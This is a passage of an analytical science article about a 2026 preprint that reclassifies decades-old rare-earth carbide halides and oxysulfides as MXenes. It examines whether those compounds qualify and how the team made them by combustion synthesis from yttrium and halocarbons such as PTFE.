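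The Stuttgart chemists also thought in terms of metal cages. Schwanitz-Schüller and Simon described their new compounds as condensed gadolinium octahedra, meaning octahedra that share atoms. Some octahedra hold single carbon atoms and others hold pairs.

But the group did notice the sheets. In *Pr2CBr*, Mattausch, Kremer and Simon (2009) heated praseodymium bromide, praseodymium and carbon to 1,140 °C for 18 days. They described the product as Pr2C sheets with bromine atoms between them, and subtitled the paper, in German, "a ferromagnet with Pr2C layers". The Linköping search would have missed this compound because the sheets share a single layer of bromine, so its elements aren't in a 2:1:2 ratio. Still, only two years before Naguib and colleagues announced the first MXene, chemists were writing about metal carbide sheets and their magnetism in a paper that MXene researchers had little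 reason to read.

### Why nobody made the connection

The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the papers predate the first MXene, which appeared in 2011, so they could not have called the compounds MXenes. That doesn't explain why the compounds stayed overlooked for the next 15 years. It also doesn't apply to two of the hafnium compounds, Hf2N2S and Hf2PTe2, for which the preprint cites papers from 2013 and 2016. The 2016 paper came from physicists studying a related zirconium compound as a possible Dirac metal, a material in which some electrons behave as if they had no mass.

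The way chemists wrote the formulas made the compounds harder to find. A search for "Zr2CCl2" will not turn up "Zr2Cl2C", and "ScClC0.5" is hard to recognise as Sc2CCl2. The letter X also caused confusion, because it stands for carbon or nitrogen in a MXene but for the halogen in Corbett's (1992) review of the field, *Coordination chemistry in the solid state*, as in M6X12. Corbett called the atom in the middle of a metal cage an "interstitial" and counted about 24 kinds that could fill one, including carbon.

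The order of the elements in the formulas explains only part of why these compounds were overlooked. Five of the nine carbide halides appear in the cited titles with the halogen before the carbon, but the other four (Gd2CBr2, Gd2CCl2, Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2) appear exactly as a MXene researcher would write them today. An online search for "Gd2CF2", for example, could have found that compound.

Language was probably a smaller obstacle. Three of the papers on the nine carbide halides have German titles, and one of those also has an English title. The Iowa papers and those by Zachariasen and Eick were all in English. French chemists also published on the oxysulfides, for example in *The Oxysulfides Me2O2S of the Elements of the Rare Earth Group*. That paper is in French, but its subject headings may have made it harder to find than the language did. The US Department of Energy's catalogue lists it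 under terms such as "acids", "melting points" and "oxidation".

The older definition of MXenes, as carbides and nitrides of transition metals, mattered more. Of the 38 compounds, 27 fall outside it because they have neither carbon nor nitrogen in the middle. Five of the remaining 11 contain a lanthanide (gadolinium, holmium or lutetium). That leaves about six compounds, all containing scandium, yttrium or zirconium, that researchers using the older definition could fairly be said to have missed.

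Researchers also missed those six because, for a long time, they looked for new MXenes among the MAX phases they could etch. The carbide halides have no layer to remove, because they form directly from the hot ingredients with the halogen already in place. They became interesting only when researchers started trying to make MXenes without etching, which may be why chemists working on direct routes were the first to rediscover them.

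The papers could still be found. An online index that carries the abstract of Schwanitz-Schüller and Simon's 1985 paper counts 71 citations and lists "MXene and MAX Phase Materials" among its topics, along with "Inorganic Chemistry and Materials" and "Rare-earth and actinide compounds". This suggests that the connection was not hard to make for any person or program that compared the two subjects. It isn't evidence that a person had recognised Gd2CBr2 as a MXene, because the index doesn't show how the topics were chosen and such labels can be very broad.

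### Rediscoveries in Chicago and Ningbo

At least two groups made part of the connection before the Linköping study, and neither appears to have needed machine learning to do it.

The first was Dmitri Talapin's group at the University of Chicago. In *Research reinvents MXene synthesis*, an article from the university's school of molecular engineering, Talapin recalls coming across a "forgotten paper" from 1986 by "the great John Corbett" that very few people knew about. The paper explained how to make layered zirconium chloride carbide, which MXene researchers write as Zr2CCl2. It was probably the paper in which Hwu, Corbett and colleagues described the scandium, yttrium and zirconium compounds together.

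Talapin's group adapted Corbett's chemistry to titanium, the metal in the most common MXenes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes*, first as a preprint and then in *Science* in 2023. The group also made Zr2CCl2 again, this time as a MXene. According to the abstract of the *Science* version, the direct route gives compounds that nobody had made from MAX phases.

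Corbett's group had established the zirconium compound's composition, structure and metallic character by 1986. The Chicago group's rediscovery in 2023 mattered because many people by then wanted sheets of this kind and were looking for easier ways to make them. UChicago PME quotes Talapin as saying that the story shows the value of exploratory research whose uses only later scientists will find. The rediscovery also depended heavily on chance, since the group had to happen upon the right paper.

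The second group is based at the Ningbo Institute of Materials Technology and Engineering, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its preprint, *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides*, appeared in October 2024, almost two years before the Linköping one. The Ningbo researchers first made layered chlorides with one chlorine atom per metal atom, such as YCl, and then inserted carbon between the two metal layers. The Ames chemists had used the same basic idea with yttrium monochloride in 1983. The Ningbo products included Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2, which the researchers called MXenes.

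All four are in the Treasure Chest. The Linköping team knew of the Ningbo work, which its preprint cites, so calling these four unrecognised is hard to justify. It would be more accurate to say that their original discoverers had not known they were MXenes and that most of the field still didn't.

News coverage of the Ningbo study also shows how easily old results are overlooked. According to *新型二维材料镧系MXene首次合成*, a report by 夏 and 黄 (2026) for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *Nature* published the study online on 22 July 2026. The headline announces the first synthesis of lanthanide MXenes, but Schleid and Meyer had reported Lu2CCl2 in 1987 and Gd2CCl2 in 1994. The headline is correct only if a compound has to be made as a MXene, under that name, to count.

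Talapin's group found one paper and built a method on it, and the Ningbo group worked through a series of metals with its own method. Neither group looked for every compound of this type. The Linköping catalogue brings together materials from chemists who had little connection to one another. It includes the oxysulfides, which seem to have played no part in either rediscovery.

### Thirty-eight or 33

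Linköping University announced "33 already existing MXenes" without explaining why the preprint had listed 38. The discrepancy remains unresolved.

The most straightforward explanation is that the team shortened the list before *Science* published it. Referees would have had a good reason to ask for this. The Ningbo study came out in *Nature* shortly before the Linköping preprint, which made it awkward to call the Ningbo compounds overlooked. Removing Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2 would leave 34. The Ningbo preprint also covers bromides of a group of metals that includes gadolinium, so Gd2CBr2 could be the fifth, bringing the total to 33. Only the arithmetic supports this, and the team could just as well have removed five other compounds because their structures didn't fit.

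The figure of 33 might instead leave out the compounds that the team made again. According to the preprint, the researchers rediscovered five MXenes with their combustion method, and 38 minus five is also 33. This seems less likely, because those five had been made before and so would belong in a count of "already existing" MXenes.

Thirty-three is also the number of candidates in the search that had an experimental tag. That figure isn't a count of overlooked MXenes, because it would include any of the 12 recognised MXenes that had a tag and it leaves out the compounds that the team found by reading old papers. A press officer could have used it by mistake.

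With the university's figure, the study would add 44 members to the MXene family instead of 49, which hardly affects the main finding. Which five compounds were left out could matter more. If they were the ones in the Ningbo study, or the five that the team made again, all five would be carbide halides, and only 6 of the remaining 33 would have carbon or nitrogen in the middle.

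## Whether the old compounds count as MXenes

The number of overlooked MXenes depends on what counts as one. Rosén helped set out the usual definition in the 2021 review by VahidMohammadi and colleagues. It covers two-dimensional materials made by etching that are carbides, nitrides or carbonitrides (which contain both carbon and nitrogen) of early transition metals. *Fundamentals of MXene synthesis* (Lim, Shekhirev and colleagues, 2022) also limits the family to transition metals.

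The preprint's definition is wider. It allows actinides as well as lanthanides as M, and "related light elements" such as oxygen, sulfur and phosphorus as X. It requires only that delamination "would yield" sheets, regardless of how chemists made the compound. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues call the 38 compounds "candidates" in the abstract and "MXene analogues" in the introduction, but near the end they count all 38 as new members of the family.

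Admitting the lanthanides is the easiest of these changes to defend. Yttrium is a transition metal, and the 2021 review lists it among the metals in known MXenes, though only in combination with others. Holmium, a lanthanide, behaves almost the same way, and in the preprint's measurements the repeating blocks of Y2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2 differ by no more than 0.02 ångströms in width or height. It would be odd to accept the first compound and reject the second. The field also seems to be moving this way, since *Nature* has published the Ningbo group's work on "lanthanide MXenes". But in their news report on that work, 夏 and 黄 still define MXenes as compounds of transition metals.

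The other changes are harder to judge, because they depend on what holds one sheet to the next.

### Bromides and fluorides

In a true stack, the terminating atoms bond only to the metal in their own sheet, and weak forces hold the sheets together. If the terminating atoms also bond to metal in the next sheet, the crystal is one continuous solid, even though it looks layered from the side.

Ho2CBr2 is a true stack of sheets. The preprint gives a gap of 3.22 ångströms between the bromine layers of neighbouring sheets, measured vertically between atom centres. Each bromine atom sits over the hollow between three others in the next sheet, which adds a sideways distance of 3.72/√3, or 2.15 ångströms. The nearest bromine atoms across the gap are therefore √(3.22² + 2.15²) ≈ 3.87 ångströms apart. Bromine atoms that touch without bonding are usually about 3.7 ångströms apart, so these are barely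 in contact.

In Ho2CF2 the gap is only 1.44 ångströms. The smaller size of fluorine atoms explains only part of the difference. In the same calculation, the nearest fluorine atoms across the gap are about 2.55 ångströms apart, closer than the 2.9 or so at which fluorine atoms merely touch, so something must be pulling the sheets together.

In *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a 3D Crystalline Stack of MXene-Like Sheets*, Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues had already explained in 2019 how the sheets of the yttrium compound Y2CF2 bond to one another. Each fluorine atom has three yttrium neighbours in its own sheet, 2.41 ångströms away, and a fourth in the next sheet, 2.45 ångströms away, so the attraction between negative fluorine and positive yttrium extends through the whole crystal. In Y2CCl2, by contrast, each chlorine atom is 2.76 ångströms from the yttrium in its own sheet and 4.77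 from the nearest yttrium in the next, which is too far to bond.

The same chemists calculated how much energy it would take to pull the layers apart. For Y2CCl2 they found 0.14 joules per square metre, less than half the figure for graphite (0.34), which separates into flakes when someone writes with a pencil. For Y2CF2 they found 0.90. Chemists have split calcium nitride, Ca2N, into thin flakes even though it needs more energy, 1.11. Druffel and colleagues thought that Y2CF2 might also split, but with more difficulty than graphite.

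The discoverers of Y2CF2 changed how they described it before the journal published their paper. The first version, released in September 2019, was titled *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets*. The journal version, published that November, added "3D" to the title and changed "MXene" to "MXene-like". In their conclusion they wrote, "Unlike MXenes, ionic bonds hold layers together." The Linköping preprint nevertheless lists Y2CF2 among eight compounds whose discoverers described them as MXenes. It also calls the 1.43-ångström gap in Tm2CF2 a "van der Waals gap", which means that only weak forces bridge it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2019 results.

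Y2CF2 does resemble a stack of separate sheets in one way. The fluorine layers act as insulation, so electrons move much more easily within a sheet of yttrium and carbon than between sheets. Vithanage, Çakır and Siriwardane (2025), who calculated the properties of such compounds, called it a "3D Y2CF2 MXene" rather than MXene-like.

### Where an oxysulfide would split

Reading one of the 16 oxysulfides, such as La2O2S, as a MXene requires placing sulfur in the middle of the sheet and oxygen on its faces, in the order O-La-S-La-O. The preprint therefore writes the formula as La2SO2. The atomic positions fit this reading, since six lanthanum atoms surround each sulfur atom, just as six metal atoms surround each carbon atom in a MXene. The crystal also has the same space group as Gd2CBr2.

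However, metal–oxygen bonds connect each of these supposed sheets to the next, in the same arrangement as the metal–fluorine bonds in Y2CF2. Larquet and Carenco (2020) explain in *Metal Oxysulfides*, a review of the whole class, that each metal atom bonds to four oxygen atoms and three sulfur atoms. If one draws the sheets as in a MXene, three of the four oxygen atoms lie on the metal atom's own sheet and the fourth belongs to the next sheet.

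The width of the gap alone would not show this. Each oxygen atom sits among four lanthanum atoms at the corners of a tetrahedron. If the tetrahedron were regular, with the lanthanum atoms 4.05 ångströms apart (the width of the repeating block), the oxygen layers on either side of the gap would be about 1.7 ångströms apart. Although strong bonds cross this gap, it would be wider than the one in Ho2CF2.

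Chemists who study oxysulfides instead describe the structure as positively charged slabs of metal and oxygen, separated by single layers of negatively charged sulfur. In this description, the gap that would separate two MXene layers runs through the middle of a slab.

An experiment on a related compound suggests that these slabs are the sturdier unit. In *Design of metastable oxychalcogenide phases by topochemical (de)intercalation of sulfur in La2O2S2*, Sasaki, Caldes and colleagues (2021) heated La2O2S2, which has twice as much sulfur as La2O2S, with rubidium metal at 200 to 350 °C. The rubidium removed half of the sulfur and left the lanthanum–oxygen slabs intact. Adding sulfur again at 200 °C restored the original compound. The evidence is indirect, because the slabs in La2O2S2 have a different internal pattern from those in La2O2S. But it suggests that an oxysulfide would split at the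 sulfur layers into slabs of metal and oxygen, rather than into sheets with sulfur in the middle.

The layers in an oxysulfide are arranged more like those in a MAX phase than those in a MXene, with a single layer of another element between slabs. VahidMohammadi and colleagues point out that chemists can get two-dimensional sheets from strongly bonded solids, as they do by etching a MAX phase. Chemists might do the same with an oxysulfide, but they would have to remove the sulfur layer, which the preprint treats as the core of the sheet.

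The same problem probably affects six other compounds in the catalogue, which have nitrogen as the termination. The title of the 2013 paper that reported Hf2N2S describes it as hafnium–nitrogen layers cross-linked by sulfur. *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* reports a similar preference in the Ningbo group's layered halides. When the group tried oxygen in place of carbon, the oxygen tended to settle among four metal atoms, not six.

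The classifier did not detect the difference. Based on the scores in the preprint, the 16 oxysulfides averaged 0.95 and the nine carbide halides 0.92. The fluorides Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2 scored lower, at 0.87 and 0.85, but if that were because the classifier had detected bonds between the sheets, the oxysulfides should have scored low too.

### Forgotten, or in every television?

In its headline, Linköping University called the compounds "hidden and forgotten", but the oxysulfides had not been forgotten. At least 11 of the university's 33 MXenes are oxysulfides, even if all five compounds missing from its count are oxysulfides too.

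Larquet and Carenco date the first report of an oxysulfide to 1827, when Mosander was treating cerium oxide with hydrogen sulfide and noticed a product that contained both oxygen and sulfur. By the 1950s, chemists were arguing about how to classify these compounds. Eastman and colleagues proposed in 1951 naming them by whether the crystal resembled the metal's oxide or its sulfide. Flahaut and colleagues objected in 1958 that this would split the lanthanide oxysulfides into two groups, although they all had the same structure and similar chemistry.

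Industry began using these compounds soon afterwards. In 1968 Royce patented yttrium and gadolinium oxysulfides as phosphors, materials that glow when electrons hit them. Yttrium oxysulfide with a little europium produced the red in television tubes and later in computer monitors. Monitors contained enough of it that engineers developed ways to recover the rare earths. In 1971 researchers tested lanthanum oxysulfide with neodymium as a laser material.

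Manufacturers use gadolinium oxysulfide in CT, PET and SPECT scanners. It is dense and contains many heavy atoms, so it absorbs X-rays well, and with a trace of terbium or praseodymium it turns them into visible light that a detector can record. Some other members of the family, such as thulium oxysulfide, have had much less attention, but specialists know the whole series.

For the oxysulfides, only the classification as MXenes is new. These uses rely on heavy atoms, on the light that the added lanthanides give off, and on a host crystal that doesn't absorb that light, not on thin sheets. Sasaki and colleagues measured a band gap of 4.13 electronvolts for ordinary La2O2S, which makes it an insulator and transparent to visible light.

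### Has anyone separated the sheets?

Delaminating a compound would settle whether it counts as a MXene. The preprint doesn't report delaminating any of the old compounds the team remade or any of the new ones. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues say only that the wider gaps in the bromides should make delamination easier. They cite encouraging work on conventional MXenes, including a 2024 study in which Gogotsi and other chemists delaminated a chlorine-terminated MXene.

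The Ningbo preprint also reports making only stacks of sheets. Its images of Er2CCl2 show particles opened up like an accordion, as etched MXenes are before delamination. Its results for a single sheet of Gd2CCl2 come from calculations. These suggest that separating the sheets would be worthwhile, because the predicted band gap rises from 0.38 to 0.54 electronvolts and changes from indirect to direct, which would make the material better at emitting light.

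Air will be an obstacle to making single sheets. Druffel and colleagues found that the surface of Y2CF2 began to oxidise during the brief move from a sealed glovebox into an instrument. After a week in air, the surface contained yttrium carbonate, although the interior of the crystals stayed intact. A single sheet has no interior that could stay intact, so they suggested working without water or oxygen. Chemists already make oxysulfide nanoparticles, as Larquet and Carenco describe, but these are very small crystals rather than sheets separated from larger ones.

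The compounds haven't been separated into sheets, but that doesn't disqualify them as MXenes under the field's usual practice. VahidMohammadi and colleagues count multilayer particles as MXenes and list two titanium nitrides in that form. But those nitrides were made by etching, which had already loosened their layers.

### How far to stretch the name

The best argument for the wider label is that it has led to useful experiments. The Linköping team chose its targets from the combinations of elements that the classifier scored most consistently as MXenes, and rare-earth carbides with halogens ranked highest. Corbett's zirconium compound had already led Talapin's group to its direct route to titanium MXenes. According to the University of Chicago, by late 2025 the group had raised the share of MXene in its product from 60 to 90 per cent by weight.

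These successes all involve carbides. According to the preprint, the rest of the catalogue could help chemists make MXenes with sulfur or phosphorus in the core. Earlier attempts, mostly with titanium, usually left those elements on the surface. Rare-earth metals might behave differently, but the oxysulfides are doubtful evidence of that if their sulfur is really the layer between the slabs.

MXene researchers had already adopted four old compounds: Nb2CS2, Ta2CS2, Ta2CSe2 and Zr2CCl2. These are a precedent for admitting compounds that are old or that nobody made by etching, but not for changing the element in the core, since all four are transition metal carbides. Even their name isn't settled, because Naguib and the other chemists who revived the niobium and tantalum sulfides called them "transition metal carbo-chalcogenides".

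A definition based only on the pattern of atoms is also hard to limit. Larquet and Carenco note that the oxysulfide structure derives from that of ordinary rare-earth oxides such as La2O3. The MXene pattern remains when oxygen takes the place of sulfur. By that pattern alone, lanthanum oxide would be a MXene with oxygen both in its core and on its faces, and only the preprint's requirement of three different elements excludes it.

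The table sorts the 38 compounds by the two features that matter most. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from atomic size or from related compounds.

| Compounds | Number | Carbon or nitrogen in the core? | Do bonds cross the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbide and nitride chlorides and bromides | 9 | Yes | No |
| Carbide fluorides | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Phosphide halides and phosphide tellurides | 5 | No | Probably not |
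| Oxysulfides | 16 | No | Yes |
| Compounds with nitrogen as the termination | 6 | No | Probably |

The nine chlorides and bromides can reasonably be called MXenes if the term includes compounds made with rare-earth metals and by direct synthesis. "MXene-like" seems the right term for the two fluorides until someone separates their sheets. The five phosphides meet the preprint's definition but not the usual one. The remaining 22 probably don't meet even the preprint's definition, because splitting them would be unlikely to yield the sheets it describes. The distinction between bromides and fluorides also applies to the team's 11 new compounds, which include both.

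## How the compounds are made by combustion

The team first tried combustion synthesis, also called self-propagating high-temperature synthesis (SHS), on three yttrium compounds that other chemists had already made: Y2CF2, Y2CBr2 and Y2CCl2. Combustion synthesis takes minutes, while the usual furnace method can take weeks. A short burst of heat starts a reaction at one point in a mixture of powders. The reaction gives off enough heat to set off the powder next to it, and a hot front travels through the rest.

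Combustion is an established way of making ceramics, including MAX phases. In *Rapid and scalable combustion synthesis of (Mo2/3Y1/3)2AlC i-MAX as the precursor*, Saffar Shamshirgar, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) reported making a MAX phase of molybdenum and yttrium this way in one minute. Their mixture contained PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, to keep the reaction going. They still had to etch the product to get a MXene. In the newer work, PTFE supplies the carbon and fluorine for the MXene itself, so the method needs no MAX phase or etching.

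### Yttrium and Teflon

PTFE is a chain of carbon atoms with two fluorine atoms on each. Y2CF2 also has two fluorine atoms for every carbon atom, so the only other ingredient is yttrium metal:

4Y + C2F4 → 2Y2CF2

Here C2F4 stands for one link of the chain. The formula mass of Y2CF2 is about 227.8, so one gram is 4.39 millimoles. Making that much takes twice as many millimoles of yttrium (8.78, or 0.78 grams) and half as many of C2F4 links (2.19, or 0.22 grams). The two masses add up to one gram because every atom ends up in the product if the reaction goes perfectly.

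According to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, an electric current heats a tungsten coil for about five seconds to start the reaction. Where the mixture reaches 300 to 400 °C, the PTFE chains break into their individual links, which are molecules of tetrafluoroethylene gas (C2F4). At about 660 °C these molecules split into fragments with one carbon atom and one to three fluorine atoms. These highly reactive fragments pass their fluorine to the yttrium.

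Yttrium binds fluorine much more strongly than carbon does, so the exchange releases a lot of heat. This heat breaks down the PTFE in the next part of the mixture, and the reaction continues without the coil until the ingredients run out. The process takes about five minutes, including cooling to room temperature, and leaves an intact green pellet.

### The bromide and the chloride

For the other two compounds, the team replaced PTFE with carbon tetrabromide (CBr4) in one and hexachloroethane (C2Cl6) in the other. Both have more halogen per carbon atom than the product, so the mixtures also need some plain carbon. The table gives the three recipes, with temperatures and purities from the preprint and masses calculated from the equations.

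| | Y2CF2 | Y2CBr2 | Y2CCl2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation | 4Y + C2F4 → 2Y2CF2 | 4Y + CBr4 + C → 2Y2CBr2 | 6Y + C2Cl6 + C → 3Y2CCl2 |
| Yttrium per gram of product | 0.78 g | 0.51 g | 0.68 g |
| Halogen source per gram | 0.22 g | 0.47 g | 0.30 g |
| Added carbon per gram | None | 0.02 g | 0.02 g |
| Calculated temperature | 1,627 K | 2,519 K | – |
| Measured temperature | 1,740 K | 2,362 K | – |
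| Phase purity, first attempt | About 60% | About 45% | – |
| Phase purity, improved recipe | About 90% | Over 85% | "High" |

Carbon tetrabromide melts at 94 °C and breaks down at about 190 °C, both far lower temperatures than for PTFE. Its reaction with yttrium is fast and very hot. The mixture for one gram of Y2CBr2 contains enough bromine to form about 0.1 litres of gas at 190 °C, or more than half a litre at the measured peak temperature. When the team pressed the mixture into a pellet, bromine escaped before it could react, and less than half of the product was Y2CBr2.

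The researchers mostly solved this problem by leaving the powder loose in a graphite-lined crucible with a fitted lid. Loose grains touch at fewer points, so heat probably spread more slowly through the mixture. The lid kept bromine vapour near the yttrium.

Hexachloroethane turns from a solid into a vapour at about 187 °C. It then breaks down into smaller molecules, including carbon tetrachloride, and finally into carbon and chlorine gas. The resulting Y2CCl2 is a brown, layered powder.

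### Calculated and measured temperatures

The adiabatic temperature is the temperature that the products would reach if all the heat of the reaction stayed in them. It comes from a heat balance:

heat released by the reaction = heat needed to warm the products from room temperature + heat needed to melt or boil any of them

In symbols, −ΔH = ∫ Cp dT + L, where ΔH is the enthalpy change of the reaction at room temperature, Cp is the heat capacity of the products, and L is the heat absorbed by melting and boiling. The integral runs from 298 K to the adiabatic temperature.

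Real mixtures lose heat to their surroundings, so they should stay below the calculated maximum temperature. *Self-Propagating High-Temperature Synthesis as an Enabling Route for High-Entropy MAX Phases*, a 2026 review of the method by Bhalli, Aydinyan and colleagues, describes measured temperatures as "invariably lower" than calculated ones. Two of the review's four authors, Roman Ivanov and Irina Hussainova, also worked on the Linköping preprint. The measured temperature for the bromide was 157 K below the calculated one, as expected, but the fluoride mixture reached 1,740 K, which is 113 K above its calculated maximum.

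The most likely reason is that the calculated value is too low. Hot solids absorb about 25 joules per kelvin for each mole of atoms, and the products in the fluoride equation contain ten moles of atoms. Heating these products from 298 to 1,627 K would take about 330 kilojoules, plus some for melting. Handbook values suggest the reaction releases far more than that. Forming a mole of yttrium fluoride (YF3) from its elements releases about 1,720 kilojoules, and splitting a mole of C2F4 links into carbon and fluorine takes roughly 820. If all the fluorine ended up in YF3, the reaction would release 4/3 × 1,720 − 820, or about 1,470 kilojoules.

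Forming Y2CF2 should release a similar amount. Wang and colleagues recount that Druffel and colleagues made it in 2019 by heating YF3 with yttrium and graphite, so it can't be much less stable than those ingredients. This rough estimate puts 1,740 K well below the true limit, as expected for a small pellet that loses heat quickly.

An error of only about 0.03 electronvolts per atom would also be enough to explain the 113 K. That is a fifth of the average difference that Biby and Musgrave found between their formation energies and those in another database. Preheating may contribute too, because the front warms the powder ahead of it. That powder starts the reaction above room temperature and can briefly become hotter than the heat balance allows. Measurement error may also contribute, because it is hard to measure the temperature of a front that passes so quickly.

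Both fluoride temperatures are also below 1,800 K, which Bhalli and colleagues give as the minimum adiabatic temperature for a reaction without gases to keep itself going. This rule of thumb may not apply here because PTFE produces gases, which carry fluorine to the yttrium faster than it could travel through a solid. If the calculated temperature is an underestimate, the reaction may meet the rule anyway.

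### How the team measured purity

The team used X-ray diffraction to find out how much of a pellet was the intended compound, because its colour and shape don't show this. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With X-rays from a copper source (1.54 ångströms), the 6.29-ångström spacing of Y2CF2 gives a reflection 14.1 degrees from the direction of the incoming beam. The wider spacing of Y2CBr2, 9.75 ångströms, gives one at 9.1 degrees. Other sets of layers give further reflections, and each compound in a mixture has its own pattern.

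Rietveld refinement, which Hugo Rietveld published in 1969, uses these patterns to work out how much of each compound is present. A program starts with the known structures of the compounds that might be present and calculates the pattern their mixture should give. It then adjusts the amounts, and details such as the dimensions of the repeating blocks, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The share of each compound by weight is proportional to S × Z × M × V, where S is how strongly the compound's pattern appears in the fit, Z is the number of formula units in the repeating block, M is the formula mass and V is the volume of the block.

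In the first attempts, Y2CF2 made up only about 60 per cent of the product, and some of the yttrium had become YF3. Yttrium tends to give up three electrons per atom. In Y2CF2, two yttrium atoms give up six electrons. The carbon atom takes four and each fluorine atom takes one. Where fluorine reaches the metal faster than carbon does, each yttrium atom can give all three electrons to fluorine instead. The team therefore added more carbon than the equation requires, which favoured the formation of Y2C, the core of the MXene sheet, and raised the purity to about 90 per cent.

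However, Rietveld refinement measures only crystalline material, and it normally scales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. If some of the extra carbon stayed in the product as soot, which isn't crystalline, the refinement wouldn't include it, and Y2CF2 could make up a little less than 90 per cent of the whole powder.

In Druffel and colleagues' synthesis, YF3 reacts with yttrium and carbon to form the MXene (2YF3 + 4Y + 3C → 3Y2CF2), so some of the leftover YF3 could do the same if it stayed hot for longer in contact with them. In combustion, the product cools within minutes. Heating it again might improve the purity but would give up part of the method's advantage. Washing out the YF3 would be difficult because it barely dissolves in water and moisture can damage the MXene.

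Chemical analysis also found equal numbers of metal and halogen atoms in Y2CF2 and Y2CBr2, as their formulas require. Electron microscope images of Y2CBr2 showed single slabs of yttrium and carbon with bromine on both faces. The identity of these compounds is therefore well supported, even though the powders are not pure. The same combustion method produced 14 compounds with heavier rare-earth metals, including the 11 new ones.

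### Seconds, heating, chemicals and water

Linköping University describes the method as completely new. It says the team made MXenes in a few seconds without external heating, using significantly fewer hazardous chemicals and less water than before.

The method is new for MXenes, according to the preprint, but each of its parts has a precedent. Combustion had already been used to make MAX phases, and the Ames chemists had made MXene-like chlorides without etching. Getting both carbon and halogen from one organic molecule also slightly predates the preprint. UChicago PME reported in December 2025 that Talapin's group had made titanium MXenes this way, using the solvent tetrachloroethylene. The solvent replaced titanium tetrachloride, which is so reactive that it etched the lab's plastic pipettes.

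"A few seconds" is plausible for the reaction itself. Bhalli and colleagues give a front speed of about 5 millimetres per second for the MAX phase Ti3AlC2, so the front would cross a one-centimetre pellet in about two seconds. The preprint's five minutes include cooling. Neither figure includes weighing and mixing the powders, but combustion is still far faster than weeks in a furnace when those steps are included.

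The preprint's phrase "no sustained external heating" is more accurate than the university's, since the coil heats the mixture for about five seconds. The rest of the energy comes from the ingredients, especially the yttrium. Producers commonly make yttrium metal by heating YF3 with calcium, which takes energy. A fair comparison with etching would include that energy, as well as the energy used to run a furnace for hours to make the MAX phase. The preprint's main text gives no energy figures for either route.

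The claim about hazardous chemicals is best supported for Y2CF2. *Organometallic-Inorganic Hybrid MXenes with Tunable Superconductivity* (2025) gives typical acid-etching recipes, which use 10 to 80 millilitres of 30 or 49 per cent hydrofluoric acid per gram of MAX phase, or roughly 3 to 45 grams of pure hydrogen fluoride. Hydrofluoric acid passes through skin and can kill by disrupting the body's calcium. The combustion recipe replaces the acid with 0.22 grams of a solid plastic per gram of product.

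PTFE is harmless at room temperature, but when overheated it breaks down into harmful gases. These include tetrafluoroethylene, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes as probably carcinogenic to humans, and perfluoroisobutene, which is highly poisonous. Mixtures of PTFE and metal powder are also a fire hazard. Military decoy flares, for example, burn a mixture of PTFE and magnesium.

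The other two halogen sources are more dangerous to handle. Carbon tetrabromide is toxic and can damage the eyes and liver, and it releases bromine when it breaks down. The same agency classes hexachloroethane as possibly carcinogenic, and its breakdown releases chlorine, which has been used as a chemical weapon. A closed reactor could contain these gases, and the reaction should consume most of them, but for the bromide and chloride the method still mainly replaces one set of hazards with another.

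Combustion saves water because it uses no liquid bath, so the powder needs no washing at that stage. In one of the acid recipes, by contrast, the chemists etched the powder for 18 hours, washed it about six times with purified water and dried it under vacuum for four hours. Another recipe took 96 hours of etching. Neither the university nor the preprint's main text gives a figure for the water saved, and any later purification or separation of the sheets would need liquids of some kind.

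### Other routes from 2023 to 2026

Several other recent methods also avoid hydrofluoric acid. Some still start from a MAX phase but remove the A layer with a molten salt or a gas.

In *Triphasic synthesis of MXenes with uniform and controlled halogen terminations*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined iodine vapour with molten halide salts. The iodine attacks the MAX phase, and the salt carries away the by-products. The resulting sheets have only the chosen halogens on their surfaces. The chlorine version of Ti3C2 conducted electricity 160 times better than one with a mixture of chlorine and oxygen. R&D World's *MXenes, the family of 2D transition metal carbides, get a clean surface* (2026) reports yields of 81 to 85 per cent and a single batch of 10 grams. Films of the chlorine version lost 12.5 per cent of their conductivity after four weeks in air, while those with the mixed surface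 lost 86.5 per cent.

Rosén is also working on etching with gases, and is a co-author of *General and scalable vapor etching and transformation platform for two-dimensional materials* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team used reactive vapours such as hydrogen chloride to make 36 two-dimensional carbides, nitrides and carbonitrides. They posted the work in July 2026, a month before the combustion preprint, and also describe their method as scalable. A group at Rice University has developed a gas-phase process that Leeson calls ultra-fast in *Gas-phase etching for faster MXene manufacturing* (2026).

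A second group of methods builds MXenes directly from simpler ingredients. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Vapor-Phase Synthesis of Ti2CCl2 MXene* (2026), titanium, titanium tetrachloride and methane react in the vapour phase to form flakes that grow wider the longer the process runs. The flakes could eventually be large enough to cover a wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Combustion is unlikely to yield such large, nearly perfect sheets because it produces a powder in one brief burst.

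Direct synthesis may also be cheaper. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Novel Scalable Fluidized Bed Gas-phase Synthesis Technique Stimulates Ti2CCl2 MXene Practical Applications* (2023) describes a reactor in which gas keeps the particles suspended, a design that chemical plants already use for other powders. *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025), a survey of the field, predicts that this route will produce large amounts of Ti2CCl2 at a price between those of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, and carbon nanotubes. Talapin told UChicago PME that his group's MXenes cost at least 100 times less than traditionally made ones.

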